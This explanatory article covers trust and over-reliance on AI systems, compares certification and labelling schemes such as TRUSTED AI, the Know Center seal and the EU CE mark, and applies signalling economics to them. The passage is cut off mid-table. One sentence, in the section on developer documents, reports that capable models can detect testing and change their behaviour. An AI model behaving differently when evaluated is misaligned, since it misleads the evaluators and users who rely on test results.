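# Trustworthiness Markers for AI Systems, Over-reliance and Responsibility

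## When is trust in an AI system misplaced?

Research on trust in AI examines how people decide whether to depend on an AI system, and how well that decision fits what the system can do. The field goes back to the 1980s, when engineers and psychologists began watching pilots, ships' crews and factory operators work with automatic controls. Some people left failed controls running, and others refused to use controls that worked. Both mistakes recur with AI systems that give medical advice, score loan applicants or write computer code. Few users can test these systems, so they rely on signs such as a company's name, a confident tone, a published test result or a seal.

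Roughly, trust is misplaced when it does not depend on how good the system is. Making this precise requires distinguishing what the user feels, what the user does and what the system can do, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most researchers start from a definition of trust that concerns colleagues at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so someone who asks a chatbot to name a goldfish is hardly trusting it with anything. Being willing to take a risk is also different from taking it. An employee may cooperate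 with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, and to an observer this looks like trust.

Mayer and colleagues found three grounds on which people judge someone worth trusting. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do the other person good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles the other person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others, as in their example of a mentor. A well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company can damage a protégé's career, and an able, honest mentor with no attachment to the protégé might use a confided mistake to benefit the firm.

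*Trust in automation* (Lee and See) applies these grounds to machines. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning whether the way it works suits the task. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A shopping assistant that knew every product but steered customers toward the ones that paid a commission would give people good grounds to trust its performance but not its purpose. Some philosophers object that a machine can only be relied on, never trusted in the full sense. However, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people find it natural to say "I trust the AI" but odd to say "I trust the moon".

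An AI system's trustworthiness is the degree to which it will do what its users depend on it to do, whatever they believe about it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) ties trustworthiness to a contract, stated or implied, that the system is capable of keeping. On this view, a system can be judged trustworthy only for a specified purpose. For example, a credit-scoring model might predict defaults well for most applicants but badly for one group. The user's own judgement of a system's trustworthiness is called perceived trustworthiness, and it can be too high or too low.

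Reliance means using a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic control but don't use it because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Everett and colleagues report that some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, while others say they trust AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revise their judgements about as much after advice from either. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) gave good reasons for distrusting AI, including invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. Social barriers made human experts harder for them to approach than the AI system. That finding comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it is better evidence that the pattern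 exists than of how common it is.

### Trust for the wrong reason

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This means that the user's trust would change if someone made the system better or worse. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted, even if the system is excellent.

A polished interface can lead users to misplace their trust. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good models and good interfaces, so the two often go together, but the interface doesn't make the predictions accurate. A user who trusts the system because of its interface would still trust it if the company put a worse model behind it. As long as the model is good, the user has no reason to feel let down, but this is luck. The company could switch to a cheaper, worse model, or a competitor could copy the design without matching the model, and the user would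 see no difference.

The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, change its real quality, and then measure their trust again. They can change the quality by handicapping the system, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right. The amount that trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. The test is hard to run because outsiders can rarely handicap a commercial system, and people need enough experience with the changed version to notice the difference. If trust hasn't changed after three questions, the trial may have been too short.

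On this account, a user's trust in an AI system can be warranted in two ways. The user can follow the system's reasoning and find that it matches sound reasoning on the subject. Most people cannot do this on most expert subjects. A layperson can trace every step of a small decision tree for a medical diagnosis without knowing whether the steps are good. Alternatively, the user can rely on outward evidence, such as a track record, test results or an expert's opinion. This is really trust in the evaluation, and it is warranted only to the extent that the tested cases resemble the ones the user will bring.

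### Counting the errors

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or giving it tasks it cannot do well. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. For example, a programmer over-relies when they accept generated code that has a security hole. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Calibration is how closely a user's reliance on a system matches its reliability.

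Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. Two users see all the answers and accept or reject each one.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 16/20 = 80% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Under-reliance | 4/80 = 5% | 8/80 = 10% |
| All answers accepted, of 100 | 92 | 76 |
| Right accepted plus wrong rejected | 80 | 88 |

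User B is better calibrated because B accepts 76 answers from an assistant that is right 80 times, while User A accepts 92. As the last row shows, A handled 80 answers properly, the same number A would have handled properly by accepting every answer unread.

The overall acceptance rate can mislead, though. If a third user accepted 80 answers at random, that rate would match the assistant's reliability, but on average the 80 would include 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so over-reliance would be 80% and under-reliance 20%. User B, by contrast, evidently has some sense of which answers to doubt. Lee and See therefore want trust to have resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Resolution means that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time.

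A questionnaire may not pick this up. If a researcher asked both users to rate their trust in the assistant from 1 to 7, both might answer 5, A because the answers read well and B because they are usually right and the doubtful ones are easy to spot. If A answered 6 and B answered 5, the ratings would correctly show that A trusts the assistant more, but not that A trusts it too much. Had the assistant been right 98 times out of 100, A's 92 acceptances would have been too few. The rating does not record which answers each user accepted or which of those were correct. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, likewise holds that a trust score alone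 cannot establish good judgement.

Questionnaires are still useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a three-item scale whose scores changed when researchers manipulated a system's trustworthiness, and predicted people's intention to rely on it. A single reading reveals little, but such a scale can be used before and after a change in the system, as the test proposed by Jacovi and colleagues requires.

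Counting how often users accept an AI system's answers ignores what they would have answered alone. A user who accepts a correct answer they already knew has hardly relied on the system, and a user who accepts a wrong answer they would have given anyway is counted as over-relying, even though the system changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe a remedy that other researchers proposed in 2023, in which users answer first, then see the system's answer and may revise their own. Researchers can then count how often users who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often users who were right at first kept their answer despite bad advice. Ten of the 22 experiments used this method, and another ten used the simpler count of acceptances.

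The choice of method changes what a percentage means. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right. That 1.7% is not comparable to user A's 80%, which is a share of the assistant's wrong answers and does not account for what A believed beforehand. Neither method works well for answers that are partly right, or for advice on a career or a marriage, where there may be no correct answer to check against.

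### What each error costs

Over-reliance can cause dramatic accidents. Lee and See recall pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. They also recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. The harm from under-reliance is easier to overlook. When operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers, they missed out on the benefits, and such losses may still add up to a great deal.

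The relative harm of the two errors depends on the task. User B accepts 12 fewer wrong answers than A and rejects 4 more right ones, so B's habits are better whenever accepting a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is usually the case, although someone brainstorming titles for a party invitation might reasonably prefer A's habits.

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) points out that lower trust reduces over-reliance only by reducing reliance of every kind. Suppose a user accepts 76 of a system's 80 right answers and 16 of its 20 wrong ones, then becomes suspicious of everything and accepts half as many of each. Over-reliance falls from 80% to 40%, but under-reliance rises from 5% to 52.5%. The user avoids 8 errors and loses 38 right answers, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer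 does nearly five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for drug doses, but it probably isn't for most office work. Rather than just trusting less, users need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on the system in the cases where relying on it would be wrong, as Visser and colleagues argue.

### What the user cannot see

Users often have no access to those reasons. The developer, meaning the organisation that built the system, can know how it performed in testing and where it tends to fail, but the user sees only a screen. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) argues that users can judge a system's trustworthiness only through cues, meaning any features they take as evidence of it. Developers and designers choose many of these cues, and users often interpret them using mental short-cuts. Users can therefore misjudge a system,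 either because a dishonest company chose cues that make a poor system look good or because they misread cues that an honest company chose.

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues break the problem into steps, based on psychologists' models of how people judge each other's personalities. For a user to judge a system accurately, a cue has to be relevant to the system's real quality and available to the user, and the user has to notice it and use it properly. For example, an assistant's error rate on employment law questions is highly relevant, but it doesn't help if the developer never publishes it, the user never comes across it, or the user reads "5% of answers wrong" as "safe to use without checking".

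Trust that was once justified can become misplaced. Developers change their systems after release, often without changing the name, and people bring new kinds of questions to them. Test results and a user's own good experiences remain reliable evidence only while the system and the questions stay much the same.

Users also get little feedback on whether an answer was right. A person who gets a wrong date for a treaty, or a slightly wrong rule about a pension, may never find out, and will remember the exchange as another success. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from real chatbot conversations in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 31.9% of them, the chatbot's answer invoked an outside authority, such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Users asked for support or disputed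 the answer in 28.7% of their replies, and otherwise carried on.

Both findings have limitations. The stored conversations may lack source links that users saw on screen, and a user who looked something up elsewhere would count as having accepted the answer. But the checking that Biswas and Lin could observe was weak, because a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim.

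## What markers of trustworthiness exist, and what do they certify?

Users can judge an AI system by more than its answers, because the company that built it, outside assessors and the state may also vouch for it. A marker of trustworthiness is a cue, such as a seal, a grade or a published report, that someone issues deliberately to show that a system meets some standard. Markers vary greatly in how much anyone examined before issuing them, and what the issuer examined is often not what a user would guess.

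### Signs from the system itself

Many AI systems show a confidence figure, links to sources or an explanation alongside an answer. These count as markers when designers add them to help users judge the answer, unlike a chatbot's assured tone, which may be unintended. Each marker applies to a single answer, and usually no outsider has checked it before the user reads it.

A confidence figure is a claim about frequency. If a system labels 200 of its answers "90% sure", about 180 of them should be right. A user can't check this from a single answer, so the figure is only as reliable as the testing behind it. A source link is more useful, because the user can open it and check whether the page supports the claim. But links were rare in the conversations that Biswas and Lin examined.

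Explanations are easy to misread as evidence of accuracy. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) lists mistakes that auditors from the testing and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA found in real AI projects. Some developers had used explanation methods to show users how far to trust a prediction, when they should have estimated its uncertainty. Others became overconfident in an object-recognition model because an explanation method indicated that the model focused on the centre of the object, which does not show how often the model is wrong.

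### Documents from the developer

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents in which a developer explains what a model is for and how it scored in tests, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. System cards, which large AI companies publish with major new models, are longer and also cover safeguards and tests for dangerous behaviour. Neither kind of card has a common pass mark. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish, even when it invites outside testers.

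*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a company that publishes little avoids this risk. A card that lists many faults may therefore reflect a more honest developer rather than a worse system. The paper also notes that capable models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

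Even accurate results describe only the model as the developer tested it. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, may add its own instructions, connect the model to its files or stop having a person review the output. A bank's customers would learn fairly little about the bank's chatbot from the underlying model's card.

### Process, product and outcome

Outside assessors examine different things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index, but a good grade doesn't show that any one product gives correct pension advice. In certification, an assessor decides whether a system or an organisation meets stated criteria, which can concern how an organisation works, how its product performs, or how the product's use affects people.

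The developer of software that looks for broken bones in X-ray images might hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The standard covers an organisation's policies, division of responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks. An auditor would want to see, for instance, that someone at the company records missed fractures and follows them up. In principle, the company could do all this and still sell software that misses a lot of fractures.

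A product certificate would require testing the software, for example on images that the developer had never used, and comparing its error rate with a permitted maximum. Even a very accurate detector might not help patients, because doctors might ignore its warnings, or might look less carefully at the images it passes as normal and miss fractures they would once have caught. To certify the outcome, an assessor would have to find out whether hospitals that use the software treat more fractures correctly than they otherwise would.

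These certificates are easy to confuse because a "Certified AI" logo on a company's website could refer to any of them. The process certificate is the least informative about the answer a user sees.

### A product certificate from start to finish

The Austrian scheme TRUSTED AI certifies products. TÜV AUSTRIA began work on it in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. TÜV AUSTRIA and the university now develop it with the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, a research company, through a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI.

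The applicant first has to define exactly what the system is for. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of software that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. Its developer must describe how the data are produced, where the software will run, and technical conditions such as the permitted sizes and colours of the parts and the resolution of the photographs.

The developer must also describe how to draw a sample of parts for testing, because the choice of sample can change the score. Suppose that 80% of the parts are blue and the rest are red, and that the software judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. It will score about 80% on a random sample, which might look acceptable, but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who mostly makes red parts needs to know which one the certificate is based on.

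The criteria come from a three-part audit catalogue covering secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part has 13 sections, from the definition of the task to the technical documentation and user guides. One section covers what happens when the system receives an input it can't handle. Under the catalogue, each system's minimum accuracy depends on the business case, the law and an analysis of the possible consequences of its errors, so two products can hold the same certificate with very different error rates.

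According to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution*, a web page about the scheme, auditors then read the documentation and interview the developers before inspecting the model and its protection against manipulation. The most important evidence is a statistical test on independent samples. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the sample size. For example, a scratch detector that judges 199 of 200 photographs correctly scores 99.5%, but a detector with a true accuracy of only 97.7%, and so an error rate more than four times as high, would do at least that well in about one test out of twenty. To show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.5%, a detector would have to judge about 600 photographs without a mistake.

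The auditors have found test sets that were too small, as well as faults that are harder to spot. Some developers had split images from one video between the training and test data, so the model was tested on near-copies of pictures it had already seen. Others had used data only from German-speaking countries for a system meant for all of Europe, or had imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real pictures. A customer who saw only the resulting accuracy figure could not have noticed these faults, which is probably the best argument for paying an outside auditor.

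If the system passes, TÜV AUSTRIA issues the certificate. It then audits the system every year and carries out a new certification after three years. Between audits, the developer has to watch for changes in the data, caused for example by a new camera or a new shade of paint, that could make the test results outdated.

TÜV Saar, another certifier, issues a certificate only when the applicant has resolved every deviation from the requirements, according to its *Certification terms and conditions* (2024). If the relevant standard requires surveillance audits, the certificate becomes invalid unless the certifier completes them and decides that it can continue. The holder must return an invalid certificate immediately. The logo can stay on a website after the certificate expires, so a buyer should look the certificate up with the certifier. TÜV AUSTRIA has an online form for this.

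TRUSTED AI sets only baseline security requirements, and Schweighofer and colleagues say that systems with relevant risks need separate certification under a security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. It checks only the core data protection requirements. TÜV AUSTRIA also restricts the scheme to supervised learning, in which a model learns a clearly defined task from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "scratched" or "intact".

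That restriction matters for agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, such as by answering email or booking travel. An agent has no comparably fixed task, and the harm it can do depends on which accounts it can reach and what it may do there without asking. A useful marker for agents would have to cover the model, those permissions, and what happens when a user grants more of them, which the scratch detector's certificate doesn't show how to do.

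The assessors' independence is also open to question. In APA-OTS's press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), TRUSTIFAI says that trust in AI comes from verifiable evidence, not self-assessment. TRUSTIFAI also offers to help companies prepare for the audit, and one of its parent organisations, TÜV AUSTRIA, then decides on the certificate. The adviser and the certifier are therefore connected, though that doesn't mean the decisions are lenient.

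### A seal with lighter rules

Austria has a newer marker that is easier to obtain and harder to interpret. Know Center, an AI research centre in Graz, announced its "Trustworthy AI" seal in August 2026 and scheduled the public presentation for 8 September, according to APA-OTS's *Pressekonferenz* (2026). The centre also promised to name one Austrian project that had already gone through the process.

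Know Center's *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026) has seven groups of criteria:

- safe operation and the protection of personal data
- outputs that people can trace, and attention to bias
- a sensible division of tasks between people and AI, which preserves human autonomy
- digital sovereignty, meaning control over one's own data and technology
- economic viability
- low energy use and other aspects of sustainability
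- digital humanism, meaning that AI should serve people and fit human values

The guideline gives no numerical thresholds for any of these criteria. Some describe a hoped-for benefit more than a test. The entire entry for economic viability, for example, is that greater autonomy of processes leads to higher productivity. Others have little to do with whether a system works. Digital sovereignty requires a research location in Europe and a European company to do the research. This may matter to a public authority worried about dependence on foreign suppliers, but it does not make a medical chatbot less likely to invent a dose.

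The timing of the examination is a bigger limitation. Know Center assesses a system during research or while it is a prototype. After that, the applicant monitors itself under a plan it writes based on the same criteria, and confirms to Know Center that it is doing so. It must keep its records for five years. The applicant commits to this self-monitoring before it receives the seal, according to Know Center's leaflet for applicants, *Trustworthy AI Erstinformation* (2026). The guideline doesn't provide for any outside audit of the finished product.

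The seal is valid for 24 months. Know Center has discretion over awarding it and over revoking it if the holder no longer meets the standards. This discretion allows experts to reject a system that is dangerous in a way the criteria didn't anticipate, but it also means that outsiders can't tell from the published rules whether a given system should have passed. Know Center calls itself an "independent qualifying body" in its *Trustworthy AI Initial Information* (2026), but the guideline has no rule against Know Center assessing a system it helped to develop.

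This doesn't show that systems with the seal are bad, and Know Center's experts may well be stricter than their rules. However, a buyer can tell fairly precisely what a TRUSTED AI certificate is based on, given its scope and thresholds, and can tell much less about the basis for the Know Center seal. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes another product scheme, from a joint academic and industrial project. The scheme assesses reliability, transparency, safety and security, and human oversight, and its developers tried out its methods on real uses.

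### The proposal to certify outcomes

In July 2026 the Digital Trust Council published a paper by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want certificates to cover what AI systems do for people once in use. Their starting point is that buyers who can't tell a carefully built system from a careless one with the same marketing won't pay extra for the careful one, so its developer gets little back for the money it spent on safety. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

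The paper compares ten instruments, including laws, standards, test suites and labels, and concludes that none combines sound governance, independently verified benefits and a signal that buyers can use. Four of them illustrate this conclusion. IEEE CertifAIEd is a certification programme from an international engineers' association, and the Digital Trust Label is a consumer label developed by the Swiss Digital Initiative. "Impact" refers to real-world effects, and "assurance" refers to checking.

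| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Coverage of lifecycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |

None of the ten instruments scored "strong" on impact. Eight scored "partial", but Papakonstantinou and colleagues also write that none requires evidence of actual benefit, so "partial" presumably means that an instrument addresses impact without requiring proof of it. Only the Digital Trust Label scored "strong" as a market signal. ISO/IEC 42001 scored "none", which seems harsh because a company can advertise that certificate like any other, though an ordinary customer may not know what it means.

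The claim that no existing instrument covers everything needed is based on only ten instruments, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues chose for variety rather than completeness and scored from documents. They were also arguing for a new kind of certificate. Even so, the two Austrian schemes, which are not among the ten, would probably not change the result. TRUSTED AI measures how well a product performs but not whether anyone is better off, and the Know Center guideline mentions productivity and sustainability without asking for measurements.

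Under the proposal, a body with no conflict of interest would examine deployed systems over time, weigh their benefits as well as their risks, and publish results that buyers could compare. Certificates would come in tiers. The lowest would use evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as safety tests and incident records, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. This approach is modeled on LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels. A building can earn a LEED certificate without doing perfectly on every criterion.

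Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope that procurement rules, insurers and investors will lead companies to have their AI systems certified. They point to SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, which no law required but which spread after large customers began to demand it from suppliers. They concede that a sound certificate could have no effect if buyers care mostly about price or convenience. Some lawmakers are also interested in outside verification. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to check AI systems against goals set by the state.

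Measuring benefit is the hard part, and the paper calls for shared measures without supplying them. If fracture patients do better after a hospital buys the X-ray software, the software may have helped, or the hospital may have hired more radiologists in the same year. The paper proposes borrowing medicine's ranking of evidence, from expert opinion up to randomised trials, so that a certificate could at least show how strong the evidence is. That seems sensible, but a randomised trial can take years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

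Benefit is also not quite the same as trustworthiness. A program that reliably writes spam does what its user depends on it to do but makes everyone else worse off. Conversely, an unreliable tutoring system might help a class on average while badly misleading some pupils. An outcome certificate would help a school decide whether to buy the tutor, but a pupil would still need to know when to doubt the tutor's answers.

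### The CE mark

The best-known state marker in Europe is the CE mark, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets European Union rules. Toys and lifts have carried it for decades. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends it to high-risk AI systems. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in robotic surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

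Before attaching the mark, a provider (roughly, the Act's term for a developer) must show that the system meets requirements covering areas such as risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't set a single accuracy figure for all systems, and no one figure would suit uses that range from exam marking to surgery.

For most high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which include hiring, education and credit, the provider does the assessment for the CE mark itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the mark. Many people would assume that a government inspector or a testing company has examined a product with this mark. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex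 III for which an outside assessment body may have a role. Even providers of these systems can choose to do the assessment themselves if they have fully applied the relevant official standards.

AI in regulated products, such as toys or medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for the product. That procedure sometimes involves an outside body, called a notified body. Where the product law lets a manufacturer use official standards and assess its own product, the amending regulation keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI.

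Self-assessment has some value because authorities can investigate and fine a provider that breaks the rules. But in most cases, the mark on a program that sorts job applications will mean that the program's maker says it complies, not that anyone else has tested whether it picks good candidates.

A CE mark also doesn't yet cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026, the date given in the paper by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A CE mark on a talking toy in December 2026 shows that the manufacturer claims to meet the rules for toys, not the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

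The delay is partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, which makes self-assessment much easier to do and to check. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Quality management is again about process, so the standards for testing a product are among those still missing.

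The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In 2029, a company might therefore lawfully use one hiring program with a CE mark and an older one without it, and the missing mark would indicate the older program's age but not its quality.

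### Labels on AI-generated content

Under a separate duty, companies in the EU have had to label AI-generated content since 2 August 2026 so that people can recognise it (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies*, 2026). Providers must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, and deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, sound or video. The amending regulation gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty for systems that were on the market before 2 August.

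These labels only identify where content came from, although they look a little like seals and come from a law whose stated aim is trustworthy AI. Nobody assesses the content before it is labelled. An AI-generated video about using an asthma inhaler gets the same label whether it shows the technique correctly or incorrectly. A doctor or a quack who films the same demonstration on a phone needs no label.

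The label is still useful when it matters whether a camera recorded an event, as with a video of a politician taking a bribe. But knowing that a machine wrote a claim about medicine or pensions does not establish whether the claim is true. A missing label establishes even less, since forgers can ignore the law and people have long forged photographs without AI.

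## When does a marker carry real information?

Judging a marker requires knowing both what the assessor examined and which companies end up with it. If makers of poor systems can get a seal as easily as makers of good ones, buyers learn nothing from it, however official it looks. In the 1970s, economists used the examples of used cars and job applicants to work out when a marker carries information.

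### The market for lemons

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Because buyers can't tell the cars apart, good and bad ones sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of the best cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars decide not to sell.

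In Akerlof's worked example, converted here into dollars, the market disappears. Owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should sell. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $7,500 on average to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $10,000. At $7,500, the average car on offer is worth only $5,625 to a buyer, and the same problem recurs at every lower price.

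AI developers are more likely to cut spending on quality than to withdraw a good system. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by the market average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply this argument to spending on AI safety.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated such a market. Participants worked through ten rounds of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. When they had no information about the systems' quality, they used AI too little if lemons were rare and too much if lemons were common. Akerlof's buyers would have left a market with so many lemons, but many participants kept using the AI systems and did worse as a result.

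Some participants saw each system's accuracy score but not the quality of its data, which also mattered. The score helped them avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but it helped less when most systems were lemons. Participants who saw both the score and the data quality avoided the lemons, yet they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision. Better information therefore helped people choose a system more than it helped them decide whether to use one.

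Akerlof lists several institutions that keep real markets from collapsing, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand works partly because disappointed customers can stop buying, which is a weaker threat when a chatbot's users seldom find out that an answer was wrong.

### What a marker has to cost

The maker of a good system can try to stand out by sending a signal, such as a seal, but this fails if makers of bad systems send it too. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a signal works. In its example, some workers' output is worth 2 to an employer and others' is worth 1, and education costs the less productive workers twice as much, counting effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

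Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with a diploma and 1 to those without. If a diploma costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the others 0.75, the less productive would be left with 0.5 if they studied and 1 if they didn't, so they don't study. The others would get 1.25 by studying, so they do. If a diploma cost only 0.8 and 0.4, everyone would study and employers would learn nothing from it. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, so a diploma is informative only when the more productive workers find it worth getting and the less productive don't.

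The same reasoning applies to a seal for AI systems. The seal distinguishes good systems from bad ones only if the value of being believed lies between what the seal costs makers of good systems and what it costs makers of bad ones. Suppose being believed is worth 100 to a maker. If the seal costs good makers 60 and bad makers 140, good makers gain 40 by getting it and bad makers would lose 40, so only good systems carry it. If it costs both 20, everyone gets it, and it doesn't help users tell good systems from bad ones. Both would also get it at costs of 60 and 90, and neither would at 120 and 200, even though the seal costs bad makers more in each case.

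Bad makers may face higher costs because they have to repair their systems to pass, or because they risk getting caught. Take the seal that costs everyone 20, and suppose the certifier starts inspecting holders. It catches 40% of the bad systems, and each maker it catches loses 300 in fines and business. The expected cost to a bad maker is now 20 + 0.4 × 300 = 140. Even if inspectors wrongly condemn 5% of good systems, good makers pay only 35 on average. A seal that is cheap to obtain can therefore still be informative if cheating is expensive.

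*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) reaches the same condition for AI agents that advertise their abilities. Users can tell good agents from bad ones only when keeping up a false claim costs more than it brings in. Otherwise they have to go by the average. If 30% of agents succeed at a task 90% of the time and the rest succeed 50% of the time, a user should expect a 62% success rate from any agent, even one of the better ones.

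Real companies also differ in how much they gain from being believed. Suppose being believed is worth 500 to a large company with a poor system and 50 to a small company with a good one. If the seal costs 60 for a good system and 140 for a poor one, the large company will get it and the small one won't, which is the reverse of what the certifier wanted.

AI companies can give many signs of trustworthiness at almost no expense. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) considers how easily a company could send a signal without behaving accordingly, and argues that a statement of ethical commitment can't by itself signal ethical intent. But Rosenstock also warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success, and that if they are, even well-meaning companies won't send them.

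### What a seal does to the odds

In practice, some bad systems will get a seal and some good ones won't. A buyer can calculate how likely a system with a seal is to be trustworthy using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose 300 of 1,000 systems are trustworthy. If 90% of these hold a seal, along with 10% of the other 700, then 270 trustworthy systems and 70 others have one. A system with the seal therefore has a 270 in 340 chance of being trustworthy, or 79%.

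| Trustworthy systems holding the seal | Other systems holding it | Chance that a system with the seal is trustworthy | Chance that a system without it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 39% |

In the middle row, the certifier still approves nearly all the trustworthy systems, but it also approves so many untrustworthy ones that the seal raises the chance that a system is trustworthy only from 30% to 39%. In the bottom row, the seal lowers that chance, so a buyer would do better to choose a system without it. In general, a seal raises the chance only if trustworthy systems are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

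The starting figure matters as well. If only 5% of systems were trustworthy, the seal in the top row would raise the chance to just 32%. A buyer usually couldn't do this calculation for a real AI seal, because certifiers publish lists of who holds their seals but not the share of bad systems that would pass.

### Web seals that went to worse sites

Something like the bottom row happened in the 2000s, when websites paid to display privacy seals. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each site's forms and measured how much junk mail followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

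| | Passed | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
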